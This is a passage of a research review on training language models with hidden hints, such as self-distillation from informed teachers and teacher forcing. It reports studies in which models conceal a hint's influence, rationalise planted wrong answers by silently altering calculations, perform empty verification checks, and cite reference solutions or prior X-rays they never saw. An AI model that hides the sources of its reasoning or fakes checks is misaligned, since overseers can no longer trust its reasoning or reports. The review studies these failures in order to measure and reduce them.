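The best support for this ranking comes from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off in both. On C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge, the student scored 63.0 with no hint, 59.5 when the hint was the final answer, and 71.3 when it was a list of steps with none of the work carried out. The table compares these results with two studies in which a model teaches itself mathematics, showing gains over the untrained student in percentage points.

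| Hint | Yu and colleagues, 1.7B student | Tian and colleagues, 8B student | Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.6 | Not tested | +1.8 |
| Final answer | −0.9 | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Plan or named method | +10.9 | +6.1 | +2.8 |
| Worked solution | +2.7 | +4.5 | +3.1 |

Providing just the final answer was harmful only in the first column. In self-distillation, it worked about as well as providing a worked solution at this size in Tian and colleagues' experiments, and slightly worse in Zhang and colleagues'. For thinking models, Kaur and colleagues found that students stayed close to their original accuracy when the teacher was given only the answer, and lost more when it was given a full solution. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model keeps deliberating if it is given the answer but no reasoning to condense.

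Plans give the best results in two of the three columns, but by very different margins. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write their plans, so the hints drew on a much stronger model's understanding of each problem. Their method also makes an unusual comparison between the larger teacher and a copy of the student that sees the same hint. Their large gain may therefore not carry over to ordinary self-distillation. Tian and colleagues report each model's best score during training, which makes all the gains in their column look larger.

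Feedback on the student's own attempt can also focus the correction on its mistakes. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copies the student's correct steps and rewrites only the faulty ones. Students did 5.27 points better with this hint than with a reference solution. A teacher with a reference solution changes its scores throughout the response, even where the student was right, because the student took a different route. With the corrected attempt, it changes them mainly at the mistakes. In the factoring problem, such feedback would keep the search through 78 and 79 and correct only an arithmetic slip. Some of the gain may come from the critic's ability, since it has to find the mistakes.

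Irrelevant hints are a useful check on all these comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with a similarly long solution to a different problem, accuracy fell by about 2 points. The content of a hint therefore matters, even when much of the improvement does not depend on it.

### Lost deliberation and pretended reasoning

These experiments show that giving a teacher the solution can make its student deliberate less and solve fewer problems, but not yet that the student pretends to reason. Word counts and test scores would also fall if the student stopped searching early and made an honest mistake. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check the reasoning steps for unsupported claims, such as "Notice that" before a false equation or a check that could not have failed. Some students also refer to a solution they never saw, which is more direct evidence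 of pretense.

Kim and colleagues print one response that comes close. The problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. After self-distillation, the model correctly worked out that the digits in the top row must sum to 8. It then ignored this condition and counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids, but the right answer is 45. To check its count, it tested the example grid from the question, which passed, and declared all 1,000 valid. Trying 000 above 999 would have exposed the mistake, because those columns add up to 27.

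The check looks like verification, but it tests only the example grid, which was given as valid in the problem. The model trained with GRPO also tested that grid, but it tried two more and got the count right. One pair of responses cannot show that self-distillation makes empty checks more common, and models already wrote them before this kind of training. Counting such checks before and after training, with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt, would show whether self-distillation makes them more common.

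Experiments that leave the hint in the prompt provide clearer cases of pretended reasoning. Dhoot gave OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer planted in a block of metadata, and tested published versions from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model hid the hint's influence in 43% of the responses that followed it, the lowest share at any stage. That share rose above 50% after preference training. In many of these responses, the model silently changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that the planted answer seemed to follow from the calculation.

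Here the model rationalised a wrong answer, but it had the hint, so it was hiding a source rather than implying one it lacked. The experiment also does not show that hint-conditioned training was the cause, because Dhoot did not vary what the training data's writers could see. In this one model, the low rate after supervised fine-tuning does not support the idea that concealment begins with copying other authors' reasoning.

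Concealment could still affect the training data that developers collect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, placed correct and incorrect hints in the prompts of thirty models. Every model was less likely to acknowledge relying on a hint when the hint was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it fell to 19 when the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. The samples of correct hints were small, and for many newer models the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning.

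In methods like STaR, the hints are normally correct, and developers keep only the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. These may be the conditions in which models are least likely to mention the hint. Deleting every trace that mentions the hint would make this worse, because it would leave only traces in which the model appears to have worked out an answer it had already seen.

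## Models that cite a solution they were never shown

A model pretends most plainly when it cites a source that was never in the prompt. Yang and colleagues observed this after on-policy self-distillation of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. In the earlier example about a sample of prices, the model took the figure of nine prices from an imaginary "reference solution" and went back over its own calculation when that solution supposedly conflicted with it. The imaginary source therefore affected the reasoning as well as its tone.

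### Leaks over 100 training steps

Yang and colleagues call such references leaks. They trained the student model on problems that a smaller reasoning model had failed in all four attempts, so the student probably could not solve many of them on its own. The teacher, a copy of the student, also received a correct reasoning trace generated by a 235-billion-parameter model.

The number of leaks rose throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they identified leaks, so the count may cover only explicit mentions of a solution or include subtler signs.

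The leaks may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate (which scales each parameter update) ten times as high for self-distillation as for GRPO in their benchmark comparison, following the method's original implementation. If they also used this higher rate when counting leaks, overly large updates could also explain why accuracy peaked early and then declined.

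They then tried two variants that pass on less of the teacher's signal. Leaks increased in all three versions, but at different rates.

| Version | What the student moves toward | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top token | Only the token the teacher considers most probable | Most |
| Full matching | The teacher's probabilities for every possible token | In between |
| Student's top token | The teacher's probability for the token the student considers most probable | Fewest |

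Yang and colleagues explain the order by how widely the hint influences each update, which they call leakage bandwidth. By that measure alone, full matching should leak the most because it covers the whole vocabulary. They add that the version using the teacher's top token concentrates the hint's influence in a single token. That is plausible, but their theory does not determine how to weigh concentration against breadth.

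### Stored solutions or copied wording?

Yang and colleagues attribute leaks to stored links between questions and hidden solutions. But the averaging result implies that a student can learn the phrase "the reference solution says" by imitating its teacher's style, without storing any solution. No one has tested this alternative directly.

Copied wording would also explain the order of the three versions. Suppose the teacher starts 60% of its checking sentences with "The reference solution". Full matching moves the student toward using the phrase 60% of the time, while the teacher's-top-token version moves it toward 100%. The student's-top-token version does little to raise the phrase's probability directly, because the phrase would almost never be the most probable one for a student without a solution.

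It could also explain the steady rise. With a fixed teacher, the student's use of the phrase should level off at about the teacher's rate. But Yang and colleagues copied the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps. Each new teacher had already learned the phrase as a student and now had a real solution to cite, so it probably used the phrase even more often.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations.

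- Count leaks separately on training problems and new ones. A stored link can only help with problems from the training set, whereas a copied phrase should appear about equally often in both.
- Compare what the model attributes to the solution with what the real solution contains. If the hidden solution to a training problem did use nine prices, the model may have stored it. Yang and colleagues do not report whether it did.
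- Give the teacher a random solution to some other problem, and draw a new one each time a question comes up. The model then has no stable link to store, but the teacher can still write "the reference solution".
- Stop the teacher from mentioning the solution. If leaks disappear but accuracy still falls, the wording is not what makes the model less accurate.

The simplest way to do the last of these is to instruct the teacher never to mention the reference, but the teacher might repeat that instruction in its reasoning, and a student that imitated it could learn to hide a source it did not have. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, by Emiliano Penaloza and colleagues, reproduces a travel-planning response in which the model's reasoning includes "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically." They use the response to illustrate a different problem and do not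 state whether the prompt contained a hint. It would be safer to set the probability of such phrases to zero in the teacher's scores.

Memorised solutions and copied wording could both contribute to leaks. A model might learn the phrase from the teacher's style and then, on a familiar training problem, complete it with something it had memorised.

### Agents that did not leak without the hint

Penaloza and colleagues got a different result with agents that used software tools to handle requests at a simulated online shop. The hints came from a larger model's successful runs. A hint could be the full list of the larger model's tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a summary written by the model being trained.

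To detect leaks, the researchers searched each of the agent's messages for ten expressions, including "privileged information", "correct tool calls", "secret" and "hint", and counted a run as leaking if any appeared. When the hint was in the prompt, the share of leaking runs rose during training for all three types of hint, and was highest for tool names alone. When Qwen3-8B worked without the hint, the share did not rise meaningfully over 300 steps.

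Training with hints still raised the model's success rate on unseen shop tasks from 3.4% to 31.1% with the best version of the method, compared with 23.9% for reinforcement learning without hints. But the keyword search is crude, because it would miss "the reference solution", the wording in Yang and colleagues' example, and would count any innocent use of "hint" or "secret".

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why only one of them found a rise.

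| | Yang and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reasoning problems, many with images | Customer service with software tools |
| Hint | A complete reasoning trace | Tool calls, tool names or a summary |
| Aim of training | Match the teacher's probabilities | Complete the task, with a penalty when outputs with and without the hint diverge |
| Action against leaks | None | A penalty for each listed expression in the final runs |
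| Detection | Not described | Search for ten expressions |

The task reward might reduce these leaks, since an agent that relies on an imaginary hint will tend to make mistakes, and the reward would then penalize what it wrote. Yang and colleagues combined self-distillation with GRPO's reward for correct answers. The combination averaged 52.91% on their benchmarks, compared with 53.86% for GRPO alone, so self-distillation still lowered performance even with the reward. They did not report how the combination affected the number of leaks.

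Another possible reason is that training could teach the agents when to mention the hint. Penaloza and colleagues' main method can train one model both with and without the hint, so the model can learn to mention a hint only when its prompt contains one. Yang and colleagues trained their model only on prompts without a solution, so whatever it copied from the teacher became its usual behavior on those prompts.

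The penalty for divergence may also have helped reduce leaks. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that "hint" was one of a few words whose probability depended most on whether the model could see the hint, so runs containing those words tended to lose reward. Their explicit penalty of 0.1 per mention contributed less, reducing leaks only slightly and leaving task performance unchanged.

The type of hint may matter too. A list of tool calls shows an agent what to do next, whereas a model can cite a worked solution as an authority. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to run both training methods on the same tasks with the same hints and count leaks in the same way.

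### Memorising a solution without citing it

Memorising a solution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to cite one. Lu and colleagues studied only memorisation. Their method can often detect whether a question and its reference answer were in a student model's training data.

The obvious test is whether the student assigns unusually high probability to the reference answer. Across 15 trained students, this test scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so the students had not become noticeably more likely to produce the reference answers from their training data than comparable answers from outside it.

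To find the remaining traces, Lu and colleagues had the student write eight responses with the question and the reference answer in its prompt. They removed the answer and measured the probability the student assigned to each token in those responses. They compared these probabilities with those from eight similar models that had not trained on that question.

In one mathematics experiment, the student gave only about 7% of tokens a higher probability than all eight comparison models did. About 83% of the tokens where its lead was largest came from questions in its training set, which made up half the questions tested. Training had therefore left traces of individual records, but only in a small share of the tokens.

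This gives Yang and colleagues' account limited support. Hidden answers leave question-specific traces in the student's parameters, but if training had taught students to recall whole solutions, the simple test of the reference answer should have worked much better. Lu and colleagues did not examine whether their students claimed to have seen a solution, so their results cannot show whether students that memorise more also make this claim more often.

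### Letting the hint set only the size of an update

If matching an informed teacher causes leaks, training that uses the hint differently should prevent them. Yang and colleagues propose RLSD, which combines GRPO with a limited form of self-distillation. As in GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each response gets an advantage, A, which is positive if it did better than the average attempt and negative if it did worse. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. RLSD adjusts it for each token:

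adjusted advantage = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × w]

Here w is T/S in responses with a positive advantage and S/T in those with a negative one, where T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the token. RLSD limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2, and the weight λ starts at 0.5. When the student solves 2x + 3 = 7, for example, a teacher that has been shown the answer, 2, will give "2x = 4" a higher probability than the student does. If the response is correct, RLSD gives those tokens more credit than filler such as "therefore".

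Yang and colleagues prove that in RLSD the hint can change the size of an update but never its direction, and they conclude that the method cannot leak information from the hint. Ordinary self-distillation, by contrast, can make a token more likely even in a response that reached a wrong answer.

That conclusion is a little too strong. If a student writes "the reference solution" in a correct response, the teacher will probably assign the phrase a higher probability than the student did, and RLSD will strengthen it slightly more than GRPO would. With the settings above, the extra credit is at most 10%. A student that almost never writes the phrase at the start of training would seldom receive this credit.

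The hint also affects training only briefly. Yang and colleagues reduce λ to zero over the first 50 steps, after which RLSD is identical to GRPO, and they report results after 200 steps. RLSD should therefore leak very little, but they do not report a leak count for it.

The evidence for RLSD is mainly its accuracy compared with self-distillation, but the two teachers were also given different information. The RLSD teacher saw only the final answer, while the self-distillation teacher saw a full reasoning trace. A teacher without a reference solution should be much less likely to mention one, even under ordinary self-distillation.

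### A repeat with different results

In *CEPO*, Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods on smaller models from the same family. They trained for 50 steps on 3,000 geometry problems and gave every teacher only the final answer. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, but the two groups used different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

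| Training | Yang and colleagues, 8B | Heakl and colleagues, 2B | Heakl and colleagues, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.49 | 39.73 | 58.36 |
| GRPO | 53.86 | 41.17 | 57.43 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 52.49 | 34.96 | 56.23 |
| RLSD | 56.18 | 40.97 | 58.51 |
| CEPO | Not tested | 43.43 | 60.56 |

The 2B figure for RLSD is the mean of its five benchmark scores, since the printed average of 40.05 does not match them.

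Self-distillation left the 8B model one point above its original score. In the repeat, it lowered the 2B model's score on all five benchmarks and the 4B model's on three. Heakl and colleagues used the same learning rate for self-distillation as for GRPO, so a tenfold higher rate cannot explain the 2B model's losses. The evidence from the 4B model is weaker, because GRPO, which uses no hint, also lowered that model's average.

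Heakl and colleagues present these losses as confirmation of leakage, but they did not count leaks. A student could also lose accuracy because it reasons less, as many students of informed teachers do. The researchers' prompt asked the model to keep its reasoning brief, and a teacher that already has the answer needs little reasoning.

Their own method, CEPO, modifies RLSD by adding a teacher conditioned on a wrong answer from one of the student's failed attempts. It replaces the ratio T/S with the ratio of the correct-answer teacher's probability to the wrong-answer teacher's. A step that only the correct answer supports gets more credit, while filler that is equally likely under both teachers gets no adjustment.

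This comparison should also cancel most of the credit for claiming to have seen an answer. Both teachers have an answer in their prompts, so both should be about equally likely to write "the sample answer says". CEPO would then give the phrase no extra credit, whereas RLSD would give it some. If leaks come mainly from copied wording, CEPO should produce slightly fewer of them than RLSD. CEPO's higher accuracy does not confirm this, because Heakl and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times that of the other methods.

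### Weakening the teacher where it disagrees

*DemoPSD* keeps the teacher as a model to imitate but reduces its influence wherever its probabilities differ sharply from the student's. At each token, the student moves toward a blend:

target ∝ T^(1 − α) × S^α

The weight α rises with the disagreement between teacher and student, up to a maximum of 0.15. Suppose the teacher would write "The reference solution" 60% of the time and the student 0.01% of the time. Ordinary self-distillation trains the student toward 60%, while the blend at the maximum α trains it toward about 26%.

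But as the student begins to use the phrase, the disagreement shrinks and the target climbs back toward 60%. The blended target matches the student only when the student matches the teacher, so in this simple case DemoPSD slows the copying but doesn't change the end point. The paper proves that its method reduces the "leakage rate", which it defines as the squared difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, scaled down by the method's own weights. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a student cites an absent source less often.

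The experiments use accuracy on unfamiliar questions as a proxy for leakage. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on science questions, with one of its own correct attempts as the hint. On harder questions from another benchmark, it averaged 54.4% after DemoPSD and 46.5% after ordinary self-distillation. In chemistry, accuracy with ordinary self-distillation reached 40.5% early in training and then fell to 28.6%.

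That is a large difference for an intervention with an average α of only 0.03 to 0.06. It suggests that training the student to match the teacher less closely can preserve skills that ordinary self-distillation damages. But a student could also lose those skills by overfitting to the training questions, without storing hidden solutions or falsely claiming to have seen them.

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists other remedies, including showing the teacher less of the reference, training only on identified reasoning errors, and removing reference-specific shortcuts from the teacher's signal. The last is closest to the experiment needed here, but researchers would have to remove the wording and the solution's content separately and count leaks after each change.

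## Teacher forcing: when the preceding text is the hint

Ordinary training contains a hint even when nobody adds one to the prompt. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token after being given the correct text before it. That text is the hint, since in use the model has to write it itself. For example, to predict the last token of a 200-token training answer, the model receives the 199 correct tokens that come before.

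Teacher forcing can cause two faults. One is exposure bias, in which one error leads to others. The other arises when the correct text reveals so much that the model never has to learn the hard step of a task, and so cannot do that step when it writes the text alone.

### Errors that lead to more errors

If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 87% of the time. Exposure bias makes further errors more likely, because after the first error the model is continuing text unlike any it trained on.

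*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early remedy. At each step in training, the method randomly shows the model either the correct previous token or one the model generated, and it shows the correct token less often as training goes on. This raised an image-captioning model's score on a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing correct tokens with random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise in general. A model that always saw its own tokens during training scored only 11.2.

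Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, linked exposure bias to invented content. They trained a German–English translation model on medical text and tested it on other material, including laws, film subtitles and the Koran. Between 33% and 35% of these translations were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% on medical text. The model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and a verse about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines."

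They then compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the German text had little influence once the model had started a wrong sentence. Further training that scored whole translations written by the model itself cut the share of unrelated ones to 26–29%. Exposure bias was therefore part of the cause, but about four fifths of the unrelated translations remained.

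Large language models also do worse after their own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them on each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then replaced a chosen share of the earlier totals in the conversation with wrong ones. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. More errors in the history still lowered accuracy at turn 100, including in models with over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect when the history was correct.

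Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, and removing earlier turns also helped models that answered directly. The reasoning models may therefore have avoided the problem by ignoring the faulty text rather than by learning to recover from it.

On-policy distillation trains a student model on text it generated. This avoids a mismatch between the text the student is trained on and the text it produces in use, but it makes the training signal less reliable because the teacher has to score text unlike its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found that a teacher's predictions on student-written text moved further from its predictions on its own text as responses got longer.

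### Defending a wrong first answer

After making a mistake, a model can also go on to make claims that it can recognise as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models answered "Yes" or "No" before showing any reasoning more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%, and both then justified their wrong answers.

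GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, although that product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor, it correctly said no. In such separate checks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These rates may somewhat overstate how well the models recognise their errors, because the correct answer was always "no" and a model inclined to say "no" would do well. Similar checks on true claims would show how much this matters.

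Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were keeping their explanations consistent with what they had already written. A person who writes "No, it isn't prime" has usually worked that out first, so a true explanation tends to follow. The model writes "No" without working it out, then continues as though someone had. This is close to the self-delusion of a student that treats a sampled birth year as established.

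The resulting derivation is false, but not because the models lack knowledge. Asking them to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, it almost always supported its answer with a claim it could reject when asked about it separately. Current reasoning models usually do some work before they answer, so committing to an answer too early should now cause fewer of these errors.

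### A plan whose first step the model never learns

Exposure bias concerns a model that predicts well from correct text and then goes astray on its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which ordinary training doesn't produce a good predictor in the first place. In their *path-star* task, several separate paths lead away from one starting point, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. Here is a small example:

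```
      ┌──> 7 ──> 3 ──> 9
  5 ──┤
      └──> 2 ──> 8 ──> 4

  Edges, shuffled:  8→4  5→7  3→9  2→8  7→3  5→2
  Start: 5    Goal: 4    Correct answer: 5, 2, 8, 4
```

The model sees only the shuffled edges, the start and the goal. The easy way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards from the goal: 4 comes from 8, 8 from 2, and 2 from 5. But the model has to write the path forwards, and during training it also sees the correct path up to each node it predicts.

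| Node to predict | Correct path so far | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Tracing the path back from the goal |
| 8 | 5, 2 | Finding the edge that starts at 2 |
| 4 | 5, 2, 8 | Finding the edge that starts at 8, or copying the goal |

Only the first choice requires a plan. The model can predict the later nodes by looking up the next edge, a shortcut Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing from the later nodes about working back from the goal.

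The model then has to learn the whole method from the first node alone. To predict that node, it must chain several lookups internally. A chain with one wrong lookup usually does no better than one with every lookup wrong, so training provides no signal when a chain is only partly right. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible chains. Under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right one grows exponentially with the length of the path.

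Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two changes to the training. *Teacherless* training replaces the correct path so far with placeholder tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. In *reversed* training, the model gives the path from the goal back to the start. The table shows the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Path length counts nodes, including the start.

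| Graph | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of length 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of length 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the model did no better than choosing a path at random. The reversed results show that it could learn to trace these paths. Teacherless training worked on some graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked backwards. On others, this training was too hard for the model to begin learning, and the two models without pretraining solved only the easiest graph, if any, this way.

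In another test of what ordinary training had taught, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large a randomly chosen first node. The model followed that path to its end at least 99.7% of the time on every graph except the one with 20 paths, whether or not the path led to the goal. Its answers therefore looked like plans, because they started in the right place and used real connections, but the model had guessed which path to take. Errors did not build up along the path either. A smaller model given the correct first node completed even paths of length 40 almost perfectly.

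### Is teacher forcing really to blame?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on small graphs with a constant supply of new examples, but also found several minor changes that let models learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing. One was to replace some of the correct path with random nodes, much like the random-word version of scheduled sampling. Another was to vary the length of the paths.

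A third change was to name a node partway along the path as the target. In the example graph, a model asked about 8 instead of 4 has to trace back only one edge to find 2, and it can then build up to longer chains. The Clever Hans cheat is still available in this version, so Frydenlund concludes that the cheat alone does not explain the failure. He argues that models fail because the original task does not include smaller versions of its hard step. He expects the problem to be much weaker in complex real tasks, which do include them.

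None of his changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, even with at most five paths. His results refute the claim that teacher forcing cannot teach this task, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that correct preceding text can use up the examples from which a model would otherwise learn to plan.

Predicting further ahead also helps. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from the same text. After seeing only "5" in the example, it has to predict both 2 and 8, and it can't use the 2 to look up the 8 because it hasn't seen the 2 yet. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two paths, however much data was used. Predicting one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples, although the model still wrote one token at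 a time when tested.

They then used trees that branch at every node, where the preceding node is no longer enough to identify the next one. Ordinary training improved with more data, as expected if the cheat had been the obstacle. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so blocking the cheat doesn't explain all of its advantage.

Multi-token prediction does not always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token models failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next internal state got nearly perfect results on all the graphs tested.

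It also matters whether the graph is in the prompt or in the model's weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure with the graph in the prompt, then had models memorise the edges of one large graph during training. Next-token training then succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, including on paths the models had never seen as a whole. It succeeded even when the path-finding examples trained models to predict only the first node, the step they fail to learn when the graph is in the prompt. The models had learned similar representations for nodes on the same path, so they could pick the first node with a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

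Reinforcement learning removes the correct preceding text, because the model writes the whole path itself. But if the model has to answer directly, the reward mostly reflects whether the first node was right, which the training answer already showed. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats the task as a hard exploration problem, since a single wrong node reduces the reward to zero and the answer format doesn't allow backtracking. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model can write out an attempt and abandon it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a related graph and argues that reinforcement learning teaches models to backtrack more efficiently than supervised fine-tuning does.

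### When the model's own guess replaces the hint

The path-star task suggests that a hint can do harm even if the student can recover it. Unlike a question about a stranger's birth year, the question contains everything needed to find the path. The model still learns to guess, because the preceding text makes most of the work unnecessary during training. A solution written with the answer in view can have the same effect. Once the training text contains "5,959 = 80² − 21²", the factors follow easily, so that line is the only one the student has to work to find.

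Accuracy averaged over tokens can hide the problem. On a graph with two paths of length five, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the other three gets 87.5% of the nodes right under teacher forcing, but only half of the paths it generates on its own reach the goal.

The missing text also differs from an outside hint because the model fills it in. A student working without a reference solution has nothing in its place, while a model missing the first node writes a guess there and builds the rest of the answer on it. This makes output that is consistent and wrong more likely, but it gives the model no reason to cite a source it never saw.

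We don't know how often this happens in ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained only on novels would learn to write contrived endings, because a good author decides on the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model in training sees both before it has to predict the resolution. They did not test this or try very large models. Huang and colleagues used a more realistic puzzle, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when they had the model predict seven tokens ahead. This is strong evidence that next-token training can leave planning unlearned outside path-finding, though it does not show that the Clever Hans cheat caused the failure.

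## Evidence from existing datasets and deployed assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately withheld information from the student. Many ordinary datasets have the same gap by accident, because the people who wrote the text had information the model isn't given. These datasets can serve as natural experiments because researchers know what the model is missing and can either supply it or remove traces of it from the training text.

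Chest X-ray reports are the clearest case. A radiologist normally compares a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and may write that an effusion (fluid around the lungs) has grown since the last scan. For years, developers trained models to write the same reports from the new X-ray alone.

### Changes since scans the model never saw

Much of this work uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 377,000 chest X-rays with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports for 18 words that usually signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. The true rate of comparisons is somewhat lower, because "change" also appears in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine".

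Models trained on these reports describe changes too. For one X-ray, a model wrote that the outline of the heart was "stable", and another wrote that the contours in the middle of the chest were "unchanged". Each statement is an unsupported specific and implies that the model has seen an earlier scan. The averaging result predicts that when a student cannot tell which patients had earlier scans, it will mention comparisons about as often as radiologists do.

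Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model to delete the comparison words from the reports, which reduced their number from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained a report-writing system on the edited reports. They describe far fewer false references in its output but give no count. The system assembles its reports from existing sentences, so editing those sentences would reduce false references even if the model had learned nothing different.

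### Editing the training reports

A model that writes its own sentences gives a better test. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) found that 43.0% of its model's reports referred to earlier reports the model had never seen. The researchers deleted sentences with such references from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The false references fell by 99.8%. The model's F1 score, which reflects how many of its stated findings are correct and how many real findings it mentions, fell by 4.0%. Only the training text had changed, so this is strong evidence that the text had taught the model to make these references.

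The 99.8% figure probably overstates the improvement, though, because Quigley and colleagues used the same word search to choose sentences for deletion and to count false references afterwards. They describe removing sentences that contained "prior" or "compar", which would leave many other comparisons in place. A sample report from their final model, trained on the edited data, still describes the contours of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" effusion. The model could therefore still write as if it had seen earlier reports, even though it had almost stopped citing them openly.

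Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that better data alone cannot solve the problem of false references to prior exams, which seems to contradict this. They had GPT-4 remove comparisons from 19,806 reports, then fine-tuned a model already trained on MIMIC-CXR on the edited reports. The share of the model's reports containing a false reference went from 51.6% to 56.0%.

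Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Each figure for the training reports is the number of lines they counted divided by the number of reports.

| Text | Lines per report that refer to an earlier examination |
|---|---|
| Training reports before editing | 2.95 |
| Training reports after editing | 1.17 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 1.34 |
| Model after fine-tuning on the edited reports | 1.28 |
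| Model after preference training | 0.28 to 0.42 |

GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans. It turned one comparison into "Findings show increased opacity", which still implies an earlier scan. Banerjee and colleagues had selected reports that were likely to contain comparisons, so even the edited versions contained more than one such line on average. The model began and stayed close to that rate, as one would expect of a model that imitates its training text.

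Preference training, using direct preference optimisation, worked much better. This method makes a preferred version of a report more probable relative to another version. Here the edited report was preferred to the original, and the two differed only where GPT-4 had made a change. A comparison that GPT-4 had missed appeared in both, so it did not distinguish them. After this training, between 21% and 27% of the model's reports referred to an earlier examination.

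In a review of 33 cases, radiologists found a clinically significant error in 85% of reports from the version with the largest reduction, compared with 64% before preference training. The rate stayed at 64% with the standard version of the method.

In this study, when a report noted which earlier scans the radiologist had consulted, the prompt also included that note. The prompt therefore sometimes gave the model evidence that an earlier scan existed, but no information about what the scan showed.

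### Supplying the earlier scan

Developers can also keep the reports unchanged and give the model the information the radiologist had. Microsoft's *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) can receive a side view of the chest as well as the front view, along with the patient's earlier X-ray and report. It can also receive the Comparison section of the radiologist's report, which lists the earlier scans the radiologist consulted, and the Technique section, which lists the views the hospital took.

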